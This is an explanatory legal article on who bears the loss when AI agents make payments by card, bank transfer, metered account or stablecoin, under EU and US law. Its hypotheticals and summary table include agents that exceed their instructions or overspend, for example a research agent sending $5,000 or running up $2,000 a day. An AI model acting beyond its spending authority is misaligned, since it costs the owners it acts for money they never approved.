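The EU is replacing the payment services law that Britain's regulations are based on. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. It would require payment companies to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and to bear losses when their fraud prevention was inadequate. These changes address fraud and would not settle who bears the loss when an agent simply misreads its instructions.

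Article 26 of a separate EU proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether a shopping agent asks before every purchase, some purchases or none. An agent provider that earns a fee for proposing a purchase would have to disclose the fee and obtain the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen never to be asked. Chargeflow notes that fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law and does not cover financial services. The rules would take effect 12 months after the final law enters into force.

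Consumers would keep their other rights when using an agent. In the EU, they can normally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, which would solve the problem of the incompatible headphones more easily than a payment dispute. This right does not cover some purchases, including flights.

### When a business's agent pays from a bank account

American businesses that send bank transfers have much weaker protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers wire transfers and other payments that a business instructs its bank to send, but not card payments. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a digital signature combined with a second check. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer normally bears the loss, even if nobody authorised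 the payment.

If a thief copies the research agent's bank key from the firm's server and uses it to send $5,000, the transfer passes the agreed procedure, so the firm bears the loss. The firm could avoid this only by proving that the thief had no inside help and did not get the key or other access from a source the firm controlled, which it can't do because the key came from its server. The firm would also bear the loss if the faulty agent sent the $5,000, because the firm had given the agent the key.

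The firm can reduce its risk by setting a written payment limit with its bank. To charge a customer for an unauthorised payment, the bank must also show that it followed any written agreement or instruction restricting which payments it accepts. If the bank agreed to a limit of $60 a day and then sent $5,000, it would struggle to charge the firm for the excess. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions would not bind the bank.

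A business also usually can't escape a purchase by arguing that software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program used to act without an individual's review. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or saw the terms. The research agent could therefore commit the firm to the archive's conditions without any employee knowing.

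The 1999 commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) describes an electronic agent as generally a "tool" of the person who uses it. It also allows courts to interpret the definition accordingly if AI becomes able to learn from experience. The act lets an individual undo certain mistakes made when dealing with someone else's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. Because this rule covers errors by individuals, it would not help a firm whose own agent made the mistake.

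General contract law may still help the firm if the seller had reason to know about the mistake. If the agent ordered 1,000 copies of the same $12 digital report, the archive should suspect a mistake, and a court might let the firm cancel the $12,000 purchase. The archive would have no such reason for suspicion if the agent bought a single report on the wrong subject.

Deciding what a seller knew is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades made automatically at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, which the court ruled it had no right to do. To judge whether the company that gained had known of the mistake, the court looked at what the programmer of its trading software knew. That software followed fixed rules, whereas the programmer of an AI agent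 may have no idea what the agent will agree to.

### Debts that grow before the bill arrives

A customer with a metered account builds up a debt as the service runs, before any invoice is sent. Under AWS's agreement, the customer owes this debt even for unauthorised use, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused that use.

Suppose the research firm bought its data on such terms, and its agent began spending $2,000 a day instead of $40 at the start of 1 March. Using Google Cloud's billing times, the debt would grow like this if nobody intervened:

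| Date | What the firm can see | What it owes for use since 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Midday, 1 March | Probably nothing yet | $1,000 |
| End of 1 March | Perhaps part of the day's cost | $2,000 |
| End of 2 March | The first day's cost | $4,000 |
| End of 31 March | Most of the month's cost, if it looks | $62,000 |
| Start of 7 April | An invoice for March | $74,000 |

The invoice would show $62,000. The firm would already owe another $12,000 for the first six days of April, and under the AWS clause it would not matter whether a bug or a thief had caused the extra use.

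Card protection also works badly when a thief steals an API key, because the $50 limit on liability for a stolen credit card does not limit the loss. Google, not the thief, charged the tyre shop's card. A US cardholder in that position would have trouble disputing the charge as unauthorised, because they had agreed to let the provider collect what the account owed. Even if the bank reversed the charge, the provider could still demand the money under the contract.

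The customer can argue that the provider caused the loss. The tyre shop's key was created for maps and began to work for Gemini without warning, so its owner has a better argument than someone who published a new Gemini key would have. But AWS's exception requires a breach of the agreement, and a dangerous default setting may not count as a breach. In practice, customers often have to ask the provider to forgive the bill.

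A metered contract protects the customer better when the seller fails to deliver. If the provider's service is down and its meter records nothing, the customer owes nothing for that time. Providers may also give credits for missed service targets. But an agent that receives a useless answer usually still has to pay for the tokens used to produce it.

### Do stablecoin payments shift the risk to buyers?

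FBT Gibbons argues that when an agent pays through x402, the system of card rules and consumer protection "does not apply at all", which could shift the whole risk to consumers. The firm notes that issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only when a government or law enforcement agency asks. An ordinary buyer whose parcel never arrives cannot demand a freeze.

A consumer whose cryptocurrency is held by a wallet company may have a claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act if it is stolen. In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a federal court in New York held that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the act. The CFPB proposed applying the act to stablecoin accounts in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal that May. If the consumer's own software holds the key, there may be no financial institution to make a refund. In either case, Regulation E, which implements the act, would not cover losses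 from an overspending agent or a dishonest seller.

Supporters of stablecoin payments can reply that escrow, insurance and small payments limit the damage. Small payments do limit losses from non-delivery. If one in 100 of the research agent's $0.006 documents never arrived, the firm would lose 24 cents a day.

But a thief or a faulty agent can make a great many small payments, and only the amount of money in the wallet limits the loss. An owner who keeps $60 in the wallet, with no automatic top-up, can lose at most $60, while one who keeps $10,000 there can lose all of it through small payments.

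Escrow helps when a seller fails to deliver a larger purchase, such as the archive's $12 report. It does little about a stolen key, because the thief can send ordinary transfers unless the wallet forbids them. It also doesn't help when the agent orders the wrong report and the archive delivers it.

Insurance could cover a stolen wallet, but it is poorly suited to small mistakes. If one in 1,000 purchases of a $12 report went wrong, the average loss would be 1.2 cents per purchase. If someone paid $30 an hour spent ten minutes checking each claim, that would add $5 to each $12 loss. The insurer would also need reliable evidence of the agent's instructions, which is why American Express requires a confirmed statement of intent. Wallet companies' theft policies commonly cover break-ins at the company but exclude losses from a customer's own leaked key.

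Card protection also costs money, even when the buyer doesn't see a separate charge. The Consumer Bankers Association says the networks fund it through fees on sellers. Stripe's standard fee on the $12 report is 5.4% of the price. If sellers pass that fee on to buyers, protection against non-delivery alone justifies it only when more than about one seller in 20 fails to deliver. The protection is worth far more for the $400 phone bought with stolen details.

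Irreversible payments therefore shift the first loss to buyers. The reply is convincing for small purchases and for sales with working escrow, but less so for theft and faulty agents unless the owner keeps the balance low. A consumer who switches from a credit card to a stablecoin gives up valuable rights, while a business that already pays by irreversible bank transfer gives up much less.

### Who pays first, and what they can do

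The table applies US law and assumes the owner reports a theft promptly. "Owner" means the consumer or business for whom the agent acts. Each cell names whoever bears the loss first, then the main recourse.

| Payment method | Stolen credentials | Agent exceeds instructions | Agent obeys, with a bad result | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card | Bank, above $50 at most; may recover from the seller | Owner; claim against the agent platform | Owner; seller's return policy | Owner; network chargeback |
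| Consumer bank transfer | Bank, above $50 at most; may pursue the thief | Owner; claim against the agent platform | Owner; seller's return policy | Owner; claim against the seller |
| Consumer credit card | Bank, above $50 at most; may recover from the seller | Owner; refuse the goods, or American Express's cover if available | Owner; refuse the goods or return them | Seller, after a billing dispute; can contest it with proof of delivery |
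| Business credit card | Bank, above $50 unless the contract differs; may recover from the seller | Owner; claim against the agent platform, or American Express's cover if available | Owner; seller's return policy | Owner; network chargeback |
| Business bank transfer | Owner, if the bank followed the agreed procedure; pursue the thief | Owner; claim against the bank if it ignored a written limit | Owner; contract claim, if any | Owner; contract claim against the seller |
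| Metered account, billed monthly | Owner; ask the provider to forgive the debt | Owner; the same request | Owner; the same request | Provider, if it recorded no use; otherwise the owner can dispute the bill |
| Prepaid credits | Owner, up to the balance and any top-ups; ask for a refund | Owner; ask for a refund | Owner; ask for a refund | Owner; ask for the credits back |
| Stablecoin, direct payment | Owner, up to the wallet balance; report it and seek a freeze | Owner; claim against the agent platform | Owner; ask the seller for a refund | Owner; ask the seller for a refund |
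| Stablecoin, in escrow | Owner; contact the operator before it releases the money | Owner; contact the operator before it releases the money | Owner; ask the seller for a refund | Owner, until the escrow returns the money; reclaim it after the deadline |
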